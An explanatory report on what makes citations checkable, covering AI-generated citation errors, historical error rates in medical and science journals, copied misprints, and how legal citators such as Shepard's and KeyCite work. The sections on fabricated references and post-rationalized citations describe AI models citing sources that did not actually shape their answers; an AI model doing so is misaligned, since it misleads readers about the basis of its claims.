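# Making AI citations checkable: lessons from legal citators and DOIs, and the infrastructure still missing

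## What makes a citation checkable?

A citation points from a statement to the source that backs it. Scholars cite to show their evidence. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show a court what the law is, and Wikipedia editors cite because the encyclopedia's rules require that readers can check what they read. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce citations too, in their answers to users and in the papers and court filings people draft with them.

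Every citation has a reference, which identifies the work, for example by author, title and year or by web address. Some also have a pinpoint, which gives the exact page, paragraph or passage the writer relies on. A citation is correct when the work exists and supports the statement. It is checkable when someone other than the writer can find out with little effort whether it is correct.

### Correct and checkable

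Correct citations are often hard to check, and wrong ones are often easy to check. A correct citation to a 600-page book, with no page number, may take a day to confirm, and a reader without the book cannot confirm it at all. If a wrong citation includes a page number and a free link, anyone who looks can find the error within a minute. For a reader with no particular reason to trust the author, the wrong citation is arguably less dangerous.

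Some citations are easier to check than others, and the simplest way to measure the difference is by time. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) had annotators check claims in machine-written news summaries against their citations. A check took 31 seconds per claim when the citation pointed to a whole passage, 14 seconds when it pointed to the exact words, and 9 seconds when it pointed to still shorter extracts tied to single claims. Those annotators already had the sources. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), an annotator took more than four hours to check a text of about 400 words that came without sources, and spent most of that time finding evidence. The two results are not strictly comparable, because judging whether a statement is true takes more work than judging whether a given passage supports it, but they give an idea of how much work a good citation saves.

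*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared systems that answer with direct quotations against systems that reword and condense. Users found the reworded answers more useful but took up to three times as long to verify them.

Money and access matter as much as time. *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information* (Harder, Velasco and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes technical verifiability (an identifier shows that the work exists) from practical verifiability (the reader can get the work). In the 5,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles of July 2014, about 74 percent of journal citations had an identifier but no confirmed free copy, and only 13 percent led to a copy that was certainly free. The 13 percent is a minimum, because the study counted only two free repositories as open. In American law, the barrier is often a subscription. *Who Checks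 the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that people who represent themselves in court usually lack access to the commercial databases lawyers use to look up cases, and are also the least equipped to notice an invented case.

Small differences in the effort needed to check a citation add up because so many people have to make that effort. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that an author structures an argument once, while every reviewer and reader who wants to verify it has to repeat the work. AI has made plausible text much easier to produce without making it comparably easier to check. Many readers respond by not checking. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked up only the few citations that seemed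 important to a paper's argument, because they lacked time and often expertise.

### Eight tests

"Is this citation good?" is really several questions, and a reader needs different things to answer each.

| Test | What a reader needs to run it |
|---|---|
| 1. The source exists | A catalogue complete enough for a missing entry to mean something |
| 2. The details match | The catalogue's record of that work |
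| 3. The reader can reach the version cited | Access, and a way to tell versions apart |
| 4. The pinpoint is right | The full text with its original page or paragraph numbers |
| 5. Quoted words appear there | The full text |
| 6. The passage supports the claim | The passage, its context, and enough knowledge to judge |
| 7. The source still stands | Later retractions, corrections or court decisions |
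| 8. The AI system fetched the source and used it | A record from the system, and evidence of what shaped the answer |

In this invented example, an AI system writes that half an hour of walking a day "lowered systolic blood pressure by 9 points" in older adults, and cites page 214 of a 2016 journal article by Okafor and Lind.

The first test of a citation is whether the cited work exists, which a reader can check by searching a catalogue. A citation to a work that does not exist is fabricated, or, as many writers call it, hallucinated. Liu and colleagues give a real example from Nevada, where a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. One match proves that a work exists, but repeated failed searches may only mean that the catalogue has gaps. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial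 LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, met this problem with web addresses. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, held no copy of it. The rule is sensible, but it also counts real pages that nobody archived as invented.

The next test is whether the details are correct. The authors, year and volume of the Okafor and Lind article all match the catalogue. If the AI system had printed volume 21 instead of volume 12, that would be a bibliographic error, meaning a wrong detail in a reference to a real work. Such errors can be hard to distinguish from fabrication. In a Pennsylvania case that Liu and colleagues describe, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes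 an audit of published papers that flagged thousands of references with invented titles and authors, attached to identifiers that lead to real but unrelated papers. A working link therefore does not settle the first test, because someone still has to compare what it leads to with what the reference describes.

The third test is whether the reader can reach the version cited. The link to Okafor and Lind may lead to a payment page, or to an early draft with different numbers. For datasets, the *Joint Declaration of Data Citation Principles* (2014), from the scholarly communication group FORCE11, calls for citations to include enough information for a reader to confirm that a version retrieved later is the one originally cited. Two cryptographic tools help with this check.

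A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes the file, even by a comma, the program will almost certainly compute a different string. A reader can therefore check whether the file has changed by comparing the hash of their copy with the one the author recorded when citing it. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012) describes the same use of hashes for detecting changes to a message.

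A digital signature also shows where a document came from. The publisher creates it from the document with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a properly implemented signature authenticates the data's origin, shows that nobody has altered the data, and prevents the signer from later denying the signature.

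Neither tool has any bearing on whether the document is true, or on whether it backs a particular claim.

If page 214 of the right version contains the blood-pressure results, the pinpoint is correct. Lawyers call a pinpoint a pincite, and some courts require one. In 2024, a federal court in Ohio warned that it would disregard citations to case law that lacked pincites. A wrong pinpoint is a small error, but it makes a citation much harder to check because the reader has to search the whole document. Checking a pinpoint also requires a copy with the original page numbers. Liu and colleagues found that automated checkers sometimes failed because they lacked these page numbers.

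The quoted words should also appear on the cited page. A text search can do most of this check, which catches a serious fault. In a 2025 Colorado case, the plaintiff attributed a sentence about courts' "inherent power to police themselves" to a Supreme Court decision that does not contain it.

The citation then fails because the AI system left out part of the sentence on page 214. The full sentence is that walking lowered systolic blood pressure by 9 points *in participants already taking medication for it*, but the AI system applied the result to older adults in general. This is a support error, a citation to a real source that does not back the claim, and no catalogue could have revealed it.

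Medical researchers call such faults quotation errors, even where the author quotes no words, and keep "citation errors" for technical slips such as misspelled names. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) puts the rate in medical writing at about one in six and separates major errors from minor ones. In one major error from the studies it covers, the claim that memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome was cited to sources that never mention the condition. A minor one is "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The walking example doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the source contains the number and the quoted words but does not support the general claim. *SemanticCite* (2025) criticises checkers that offer only "supported" and "unsupported" as verdicts, because neither verdict fits a claim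 whose core matches the source but which omits a needed qualification.

Leaving out a source's qualifications can seriously mislead readers. Fang and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Google Scholar now lists more than 1,700 citations of the letter, and authors have often used it as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter was real and easy to find, so every one of those citations would have passed the first two tests.

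The seventh test requires information from outside the document. Suppose the journal printed a correction in 2018 saying that the fall was 4 points, not 9. A reader with the 2016 file would see no sign of the correction, even with a matching hash and a valid signature, because it was published later and elsewhere. Retractions and decisions that overrule earlier cases pose the same problem. Even a published correction may go unnoticed. Fang and colleagues give the example of the designer Don Norman's account of "affordances", which critics say departs from the psychologist James Gibson's original concept. Norman published an erratum, but authors kept repeating the misreading.

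Most studies count fabricated citations, bibliographic errors and support errors, but the table also includes paywalled and retracted sources, which fit none of these three types. The word "hallucination" is even less precise. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) notes that writers use it for wrong details, for references that match no publication, and for findings credited to the wrong study. Liu and colleagues count mismatched case names but leave out real cases that fail to support the claim. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore measure quite different things.

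### From memory or from retrieved documents

Which tests an AI citation is likely to fail depends on how the model produced it. A model can produce a citation from memory, using patterns it learned from a very large body of text. It has no catalogue to consult after training, so it composes a reference as it composes any other sentence, from words that usually appear together.

When a model writes a citation from memory, each part can look plausible even though the whole matches no real paper. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real surnames from a field recombined into author lists that belong to no paper, real journals paired with titles they never published, and titles that resemble a real one without matching it. In the studies that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews, titles are the most accurate field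 when the cited work is real, and DOIs, the identifiers that most journal articles carry, are the least accurate. This is to be expected, since a title follows from the subject and a DOI is close to arbitrary. One of those studies also found that models reproduce much-cited papers more accurately, presumably because the training text mentions them more often. Citations from memory are therefore most likely to fail the first two tests, especially for obscure works, where readers are least likely to notice.

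The other way is retrieval, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software searches the web or a database and puts passages from the documents it finds into the model's input. The model then writes an answer with markers that point to those passages. Because the documents exist, we would expect failures to shift to those further down the table, where a source doesn't support the claim, is an outdated version, or no longer stands.

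They largely do, but the early failures persist. The models and agents that Rao and colleagues examined all had web search, yet each still cited some web addresses that didn't work and had no archived copy. The researchers suspect that a model working through many pages blends their addresses into new ones, but they couldn't inspect the commercial systems to confirm this. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes that a model can also receive a correct record from a database and corrupt it while writing the reference.

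A system can avoid that by never letting the model write the reference. In Guan's design, the model ends each sentence with a short code, and ordinary software looks up the code in a stored table to find the exact passage in the source. Every sentence then links to a real source, however badly the model performs. Guan adds that the passage may still fail to support the sentence.

Retrieval also brings in the eighth test. Suppose the system's log shows that it fetched a newspaper story about the walking trial but never opened the article itself. The reference to Okafor and Lind would then have come from the story or from memory, and the citation would misstate where the answer came from. Even if the log shows that the system opened the article, it may not have used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only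 if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Their example of an unfaithful citation, which they call post-rationalization, is a model that writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct and looks identical to one from a model that relied on the page.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows how to catch it. A small open model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of that answer into another passage, the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, even though the Ledger passage was still available. Across the four related models in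 the full experiment, between 7.5 and 18.6 percent of citations moved this way on questions drawn from Wikipedia, and between 2.9 and 5.9 percent on questions drawn from other web pages, depending on the model and the set of questions. The test shows that a citation can follow matching words instead of meaning, but finding out what produced the answer would require looking inside the model.

How much a post-rationalized citation matters depends on the reader. Someone who opens the cited page and finds clear support has what they need, however the model produced the answer. But most people open few of the cited pages and take a citation as a sign that the answer is based on a source. A post-rationalized citation misleads them even when it is correct, and they couldn't detect this by reading the cited page.

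## How often were citations wrong before language models?

Since 1985, researchers have been measuring how often people make citation errors. Their results give a baseline for AI citations. Most of the studies come from medicine, and most look for support errors.

### Medicine

In 1985, De Lacey, Record and Wade published what was probably the first count. They took 300 citations from medical journals, including the *BMJ*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and compared each statement with its source. According to Jergas and Baethge's *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), 15 percent contained support errors, and the researchers considered 6.3 percent "seriously misleading". They called an error major if the citing text seriously misrepresented the source or bore no resemblance to it, and minor if it could mislead but left the basic meaning intact. Most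 later studies kept this division. The Korsakoff's syndrome and abscess examples described earlier come from the 1985 study.

Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives more examples. In one major error, the citing paper reassured readers that its human subjects had blood lead levels below those usually linked to kidney failure. But the cited study was of rats, and those poisoned when young still had failing kidneys even after their lead levels had returned to normal. In a minor error, a paper stated that serum retinol had no association with cancer, but cited a study that had looked only at breast cancer. This omission is like the one in the walking example, and it might not seem minor to a reader who wanted to know about lung cancer.

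In 2025, Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies of this kind, covering about 32,000 citations that appeared between 1984 and 2022. Besides major and minor errors, some of the studies counted secondary citations, such as when an author cites a review for a result that the review took from another source.

| Type of error | Studies | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
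| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary citations | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

The rows do not add up because each is based on a different set of studies. The confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the average, which is fairly small. The prediction interval shows where the rate in one further study would probably fall, and for all errors it runs from 5 to 46 percent. A reader can therefore infer very little about any particular journal from the average.

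Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals that used similar methods a year or two apart but found error rates of 34.2 and 17.9 percent. Two journals appeared in both studies, and their rates hardly differed, at 22.8 and 20.0 percent for one and 15.8 and 16.2 percent for the other. The gap seems to come from the other journals in each sample. Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for journals with higher impact factors to have fewer errors, so prestige is a poor guide to which journals are careful.

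Few of the errors concern minor points. In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge rated how much each wrong citation mattered to the citing paper's message. About a fifth were of high importance, three quarters were of intermediate importance, and 5 percent were negligible.

### Has the rate fallen?

In their 2015 review, Jergas and Baethge put the total error rate at 25.4 percent. Ten years later they put it at 16.9 percent. Most of the drop comes from a change in the denominator rather than from an improvement in accuracy.

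An article lists each reference once but may cite it several times, so the error rate is lower when errors are divided by citations instead of references. Most of the early studies divided by references, and the 2015 review did the same. Mogull objected that the result was not a true percentage. In the 15 studies that Mogull reanalysed, dividing 804 errors by 3,337 references gave a rate of 24.1 percent. Dividing the same errors by an estimated 5,535 citations gave 14.5 percent.

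For their 2025 review, Baethge and Jergas also calculated the error rate by dividing by the number of citations. Where a study had reported only the number of references, they estimated the number of citations by multiplying by 1.56, the average number of citations per reference in the studies that gave both. They then applied the new method to the 28 studies from their 2015 review and got an error rate of 17.0 percent, almost the same as the 2025 review's rate.

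The new method may overcorrect. Many of the early studies recorded at most one error per reference, so dividing by all the estimated citations counts any further errors as correct. Error rates averaged 12.7 percent in the 22 studies that needed the adjustment and 21.5 percent in the 24 that did not. Baethge and Jergas consider their estimate conservative, and the true average could well be nearer one in five than one in six.

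Baethge and Jergas also tested for a trend across the years in which the citations appeared, and found none (p = 0.85). The confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall in the error rate from 17 to about 13 percent over ten years, or a rise to 20 percent, so an improvement may have gone undetected. Still, there is no sign that online journals and DOIs, which made sources much easier to find, led authors to represent them more accurately. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be one of the last largely unaffected by AI.

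### Other fields

Outside medicine, researchers have reported error rates of about one in four, but that figure can include citations that are impossible to check as well as those whose source does not support the statement. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found an error rate of 25 percent. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020) reports that the citations came from *Science*, *Nature* and three other prominent journals, and breaks down the errors. In 8.5 percent of citations, the source did not support the statement, and in another 3.6 percent it supported the statement only in part. Another 12.9 percent were "impossible to substantiate", because no outside source could have shown whether the statement was true. For example, some papers replaced their methods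 section with a sentence saying they had used another paper's methods. A reader can look up the other paper but cannot tell whether the citing authors changed a step.

Under the medical definition, the support error rate in these journals was about 12 percent, somewhat lower than in medicine. The other half of the 25 percent were citations that nobody could check.

The two researchers spent two months checking the citations. One citation was to an old 1,000-page medical textbook and gave no page number. They eventually found support for the claim, but Cumberledge called it hard work. *How to Reduce Errors and Improve Transparency by Using More Precise Citations* proposes that authors add a few characters to each citation to show where the information appears in the cited paper. This would turn ordinary scientific citations into pinpoint citations.

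Cumberledge and colleagues later checked leading history journals and again found that about a quarter of citations failed. Historians often cite archives, where a check can take far more work. *History's Footnote Problem* describes Douma's attempt to verify two footnotes about Augustus Schade, a minister who defrauded investors in a Panama land scheme and killed himself in 1913. The footnotes, in a peer-reviewed article, cited correspondence between Schade and American officials from 1916 and 1920, after his death. The article's author did not answer an email, so Douma went to the US National Archives in Maryland. The footnotes gave only a record group, which can fill thousands of boxes, and a volume number, although the archive does not arrange record groups by volume. Douma searched thousands of documents over several hours and found no mention of Schade. The search could not settle whether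 the cited documents exist, but Douma still thinks they probably do and that the author mixed up some notes.

For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) emailed almost 128,000 researchers, showed each a passage from a published article that cited their work, and asked whether the citation was appropriate. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6 percent said it was not. In answer to a separate question, 8.1 percent said their article contradicted the statement citing it or had nothing to do with it. These figures are very close to the medical averages for all errors and for major errors, respectively.

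Only about 2 percent of the researchers replied, which Wakeling and colleagues attribute mainly to spam filters, and those who did may not be typical. Four fifths worked in the health or life sciences, so the survey is weak evidence about the humanities. Still, authors judging citations of their own work arrived at rates similar to those of specialists judging samples from journals, which is reassuring because the two groups are likely to make different mistakes. Wakeling and colleagues also describe a project that found a lower rate. Pavlovic and colleagues (2021) examined 7,438 citations of 27 much-cited biomedical papers, consulted the papers' first authors about doubtful cases, and found errors in 9.2 percent.

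### How raters decide

Each of these rates depends on someone's judgement that a source does not support a claim. In the more careful studies, two or more specialists read the statement and the source independently, label the citation, and settle disagreements by discussion. Some studies use the labels "major" and "minor". Others follow Smith and Cumberledge's scheme. *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature* (2024) adapts that scheme. In its version, a source "partially substantiates" a statement if the statement contains a small error that does not defeat its purpose. "Unsubstantiated" covers sources that contradict the statement, are unrelated to it, or lack the information.

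Jergas and Baethge give some evidence that pedantic raters are not the reason the rates are high. Suppose a paper says that psychiatrists have debated a question for a long time, and cites several articles. Strictly, that claim needs a source saying the debate has been long, but the raters in a study Baethge co-wrote accepted articles that were merely examples of the debate. The examples published in other studies suggest that most raters were about as lenient.

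Simplification is harder to judge, because every citation leaves something out. About a quarter of the authors surveyed by Wakeling and colleagues said that the citing article oversimplified their work, but 44 percent of those still considered the citation appropriate. Two sensible raters could label the same citation differently. For example, one respondent noted that the citing paper had correctly described how certain immune cells clear debris, but had not mentioned that the finding applied only "in young settings".

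The usual measure of agreement between raters is kappa, which is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Baethge and Jergas report an average kappa of 0.73, with a range from 0.61 to 0.96, but only seven of their 46 studies gave a figure. By convention 0.73 counts as good agreement, but raters can still disagree about many of the citations that either of them rejects. If two raters each reject 17 of the same 100 citations, with a kappa of 0.73, they would agree in rejecting about 13, and each would reject about four that the other accepts. They would therefore disagree about eight of the 21 citations that at least one of them rejects.

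Raters seem to disagree mostly about minor errors. In the only study in the 2015 review that reported agreement separately by severity, kappa for minor errors was 0.26. The rate of major errors, about 8 percent, is therefore more reliable and probably the better one to compare with AI systems. Disagreement between raters also limits the scores software can get, because a program tested against one rater's labels will be marked wrong on some citations where a second rater would have agreed with its answer.

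### Wrong details, and the case of law reviews

Bibliographic errors were more common than support errors, but most did little harm. *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals* (Wager and Middleton, 2021) gives median rates of 38 percent for bibliographic errors and 20 percent for support errors, from studies published up to 2007. Vargas-Origel, Gómez-Martínez and Vargas-Nieto (2001) found errors in 29.7 percent of references in four paediatric journals, and major errors in 1 to 4 percent, depending on the journal. Raja and Cooper checked all 2,561 references that *Emergency Medicine Journal* printed in 2003 and found errors in 19 percent and major errors in 8 percent (*How accurate are the references in Emergency Medical Journal?*).

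How AI compares with human authors depends on which errors a study counts. A model that gets 30 percent of its references wrong is doing about as well as authors did in those paediatric journals if the study counts every missing initial, but many times worse if it counts only errors that seriously damage the reference.

American law reviews may be an exception. Student editors run most of them, and before publication they compare each footnote with its source, a practice called cite-checking. Dewey and Zopfi-Jordan write in *Mitigating Citation Errors in the Interlibrary Loan System* that journals in most disciplines have long had high rates of citation errors, and that law reviews are a rare exception because of this checking. Their paper is about library loans, where a wrong volume number sends a librarian after the wrong item, so the remark probably refers to bibliographic errors. It does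 not show how often the source behind a law review footnote supports the sentence above it, although cite-checkers are supposed to check that too.

It also does not cover the documents that courts use. Briefs and judicial opinions do not go through a law review's editing, and the medical studies are a poor substitute for measuring errors in them directly. We therefore lack the kind of baseline that medicine has for comparing lawyers' citations before and after AI. Citators, which lawyers rely on to learn whether a case still stands, also make errors.

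### How errors spread

Authors often copy citations from other papers, along with any errors. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) used misprints to estimate how often this happens. They examined about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The volume, page or year was wrong in 196 of them, but these contained only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Because two authors are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, Simkin and Roychowdhury reasoned that most of the 151 repeats came from authors who copied the reference from someone else's list.

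As a rough estimate, 45 out of 196 authors, or 23 percent, took the details from the original, assuming that those who introduced the 45 misprints had all consulted it and the other 151 had copied.

That is too simple, because an author can also make a new misprint while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new author finds the reference in a paper that already cites the work. With probability R the author goes to the original for the details, and otherwise copies them. In either case the author introduces a new misprint with probability M. After N citations, the expected number of distinct misprints, D, is N × M. The total number of misprints, T, grows faster, because copying reproduces old ones. Each new citation contains a misprint with probability

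M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N.

The first term covers new misprints. The second covers authors who copy, make no new slip, and happen to copy a reference that is already wrong. Once the share of misprinted citations settles down, it must equal this probability, which gives T/N = M / (R + M − RM). Replacing M with D/N and solving for R gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D).

For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, R is 0.22, or 0.17 after allowing for the fact that the share of misprints was still growing. Simkin and Roychowdhury's later paper, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, extended the analysis to twelve well-known physics papers and concluded that authors copy between 70 and 90 percent of scientific citations from other reference lists.

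Critics questioned whether all the repeats were copies, since some misprints are easier to make than others and a few authors might make the same one by chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that a typical reference has more than fifty likely misprints. A misprint that accounted for a fiftieth of all slips should have appeared about four times among the 196, not 78. Some repeats came from authors citing the same paper again with their own old mistake, and correcting for this raised the rough estimate from 23 to 29 percent. The citation database had also introduced some errors. When the two researchers looked up 88 supposedly misprinted citations in the original articles, 16 were correct. None of these corrections comes close to removing the effect.

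The title of the first paper drew more objections, because it implies that authors who copy a reference have not read the work. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), calls this a fallacy, since a scientist may read a paper and later look up its details somewhere else. Eugene Garfield, who founded the citation index that supplied the data, made the same point. Simkin and Roychowdhury had defined a "reader" generously, as anyone who took the details from the original or another trusted source. They concede in *An introduction to the theory of citing* that they cannot rigorously prove that copiers did not read the paper. The US government's Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003) reported that a physicist who had studied citation statistics put the share who read the original at 50 percent.

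The evidence that authors copy references is strong, at least for famous papers, the only ones with enough misprints to analyse, but the evidence that most authors did not read what they cited is much weaker. Still, someone who repeats a wrong page number has evidently not checked the finished reference against the source, even if they had read the source earlier. A reference that appears in fifty papers may have been checked independently only once or twice, so its popularity is poor evidence that it is right.

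Misreadings also spread from paper to paper. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) compares 13 million citing sentences with the findings they cite. When one paper reports a finding inaccurately, later papers that cite both it and the original drift even further from the original. The study calls this the "telephone effect", after the children's game. The intermediate paper seems to have influenced the later authors even though they also cited the original.

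Stang and colleagues (2018) traced citations of a commentary that had criticised the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. According to Wakeling and colleagues, 98 percent of the indirect quotations presented the commentary as supporting use of the scale in systematic reviews, when it had argued the opposite. Stang and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the review authors who cited the commentary had not read it. This conclusion is better founded than the one about misprints, because it is hard to read a short critique and mistake it for an endorsement. A 2009 *BMJ* editorial, published with Steven Greenberg's analysis of a citation network, had warned of this kind of spread. As EASE's *Journals should police citations* (2009) summarises the editorial, other authors can replicate a bad citation until the result is "bias, amplification,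 and invention".

Authors who notice that others have misrepresented their work seldom do anything about it. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 46 percent of respondents had seen an inappropriate citation of their work and taken no action, while 11 percent had seen one and acted. Only 3 percent had contacted a journal editor. Authors have little incentive to complain, because even a wrong citation adds to their citation count. Most of these errors therefore stay in the literature, and Baethge and Jergas warn that AI systems that depend on it may repeat them.

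## How do legal citators let a reader check a case, and how often do they err?

American courts decide disputes partly by applying the rules of earlier decisions, so an argument may fail if it rests on a case that a later court has rejected. Lawyers say that such a case is no longer "good law", even if it is real, correctly cited and accurately described. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and shows how they treated it. Readers can use it for the seventh of the eight tests, whether the source still stands.

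Court decisions can lose force in several ways. A higher court may reverse a decision on appeal in the same dispute. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that this happens to about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions. A court may also overrule a decision years later, in an unrelated dispute, by declaring its rule wrong. The US Supreme Court rarely does so openly, and *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) lists only 236 examples between 1789 and 2025. More often, later courts criticise a decision or "distinguish" it, finding the facts before them different enough that its rule does not apply. A distinguished case is still good law, but a lawyer who cites it needs to know its limits.

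### From gummed slips to online services

*Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993) traces the first American citator to a mistake by Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Gray, Maine. Greenleaf relied in court on an English decision that seemed to settle the issue, then learned from the court that another decision had overruled it. He set out to find which other apparently sound cases had lost their force, and in 1821 he published a list of about 600. The Supreme Court justice Joseph Story, who sent additions, had earlier suggested marking such cases with letters, D for doubted and O for overruled. Story also warned that judges often hint at doubts about a case without clearly rejecting it, a difficulty citators still have.

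Courts issued decisions too quickly for any single book to keep up. According to an 1895 study, a lawyer would need to read 200 pages a day, 300 days a year, to get through the reports published in the United States. Samuel Linn, who compiled an index for Pennsylvania in 1857, pointed out that a reader can use the citations in a case to trace a legal principle back to earlier decisions, but not forward to later ones, which did not exist when the case was decided.

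Frank Shepard, a Chicago law-book salesman, started the index that came to dominate the field in 1873 or 1875 (accounts differ). For each case, Shepard printed a column of numbers giving the volume and page of every later decision that cited it. The columns came on gummed paper, to be cut up and pasted into the margins of the law reports. They did not show what the later decisions said about the case, so a lawyer had to look up every one. Several rivals offered more information, but most published only one book. Shepard planned to cover every state and issued regular supplements, and Ogden thinks this rescued a mediocre product. By 1903, three years after Shepard's death, the company had added letters to show whether a later court had followed, criticised, limited or overruled a case.

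Shepard's went online in 1980 through Westlaw, one of the two main databases of American law, and soon after through the other, Lexis. At first the online version was no more current than the printed volumes, and a new decision could take months to appear. Westlaw introduced its own citator, KeyCite, in the 1990s, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*. Shepard's now belongs to Lexis, and a third large service, Bloomberg Law, has a citator called BCite.

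Scientific citation indexes adopted the legal citators' practice of listing later citations, but not their treatment labels. Eugene Garfield, whose citation index supplied the data for the studies of copied misprints, was struggling to design an index when a former vice-president of Shepard's suggested looking at how Shepard's worked. The State Bar of Michigan credits that discovery with changing his approach. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) noted that medical indexing still made no judgements about how later papers treated earlier ones. For example, Google Scholar's list of papers citing the 1980 letter on addiction does not separate those that relied on the letter from those that criticised how others had used it.

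### How a case gets its warning

The commercial services disclose little about their methods. Kirschenfeld, for example, could only guess how KeyCite measures how deeply a later decision discusses a case. Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free case-law database CourtListener, has been more open about the citator it is building. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes the steps.

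When a court issues a new decision, software first finds every earlier case it mentions. This is difficult because a judge who has cited *Miranda v. Arizona* in full may later write only "Miranda" or "id., at 508". Publishers have traditionally employed lawyers to then read what the court said about each case. Free Law Project instead gives a language model the six sentences before and after each mention, and tells it whether they come from the court's main opinion or a dissent, since a dissenting judge cannot overrule anything. The lawyer or model labels how the court treated the earlier case, and the citator displays a warning beside that case.

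Shepard's uses a fixed set of labels with published definitions. Kirschenfeld's study involved these four.

| Label in Shepard's | What it means | Usual signal |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguished by | The facts differ, or the law applies differently | Yellow triangle |
| Criticized by | The later court disagrees, but may lack the power to change the case's standing | Yellow triangle |
| Questioned by | The later court doubts that the case still holds, because of something that has happened since | Orange box with a Q |
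| Overruled in part by | The same court has expressly nullified part of the decision | Red hexagon |

When Kirschenfeld examined KeyCite, it had only red and yellow flags, and it took its labels from the language of the decisions without defining them. A set of 227 cases with yellow flags had 57 different labels.

*Brandenburger v. Thompson*, one of the cases in the study, shows why the label matters. Its citation, 494 F.2d 885, refers to page 885 of volume 494 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. In this 1974 case, a federal appeals court accepted that people who sue to enforce an important public policy may recover their legal fees. The Supreme Court rejected this theory in *Alyeska Pipeline*. A trial court in Ohio then listed *Brandenburger* with four similar decisions and noted that the Supreme Court had "expressly disapproved" the theory behind them.

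The Ohio court reported that a higher court had removed the basis for *Brandenburger*, but did not itself disagree with the case. Shepard's used the label for this situation, "questioned by", with an orange Q. KeyCite used "disagreed with by" and a yellow flag, which according to Westlaw meant that a case had some negative history but had not been reversed. A lawyer could easily have concluded that one trial judge in Ohio held a different opinion, when in fact the theory was no longer valid in any federal court.

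The example also shows that a citator depends heavily on what judges write down. The Ohio court put *Brandenburger* and *Alyeska Pipeline* in the same paragraph, which gave the citators something to find. When a court discards a rule without naming the cases that established it, and no later court spells out the connection, an index built from citations has nothing to record. Filevine, a software company that launched a rival citator in September 2026, reports that when it tested 14 such "silent" rejections, KeyCite and Shepard's caught none and its own product caught them all. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence of how the products compare overall, but it is easy to see why the older services would struggle with such cases.

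Strict labeling rules can also produce odd results. Linn would not list a case as overruled unless a court had used that word, and Shepard's later adopted a similar policy. As a result, when Ogden was writing in 1993, Shepard's still did not mark *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed racial segregation, as overruled.

### How often the labels are wrong

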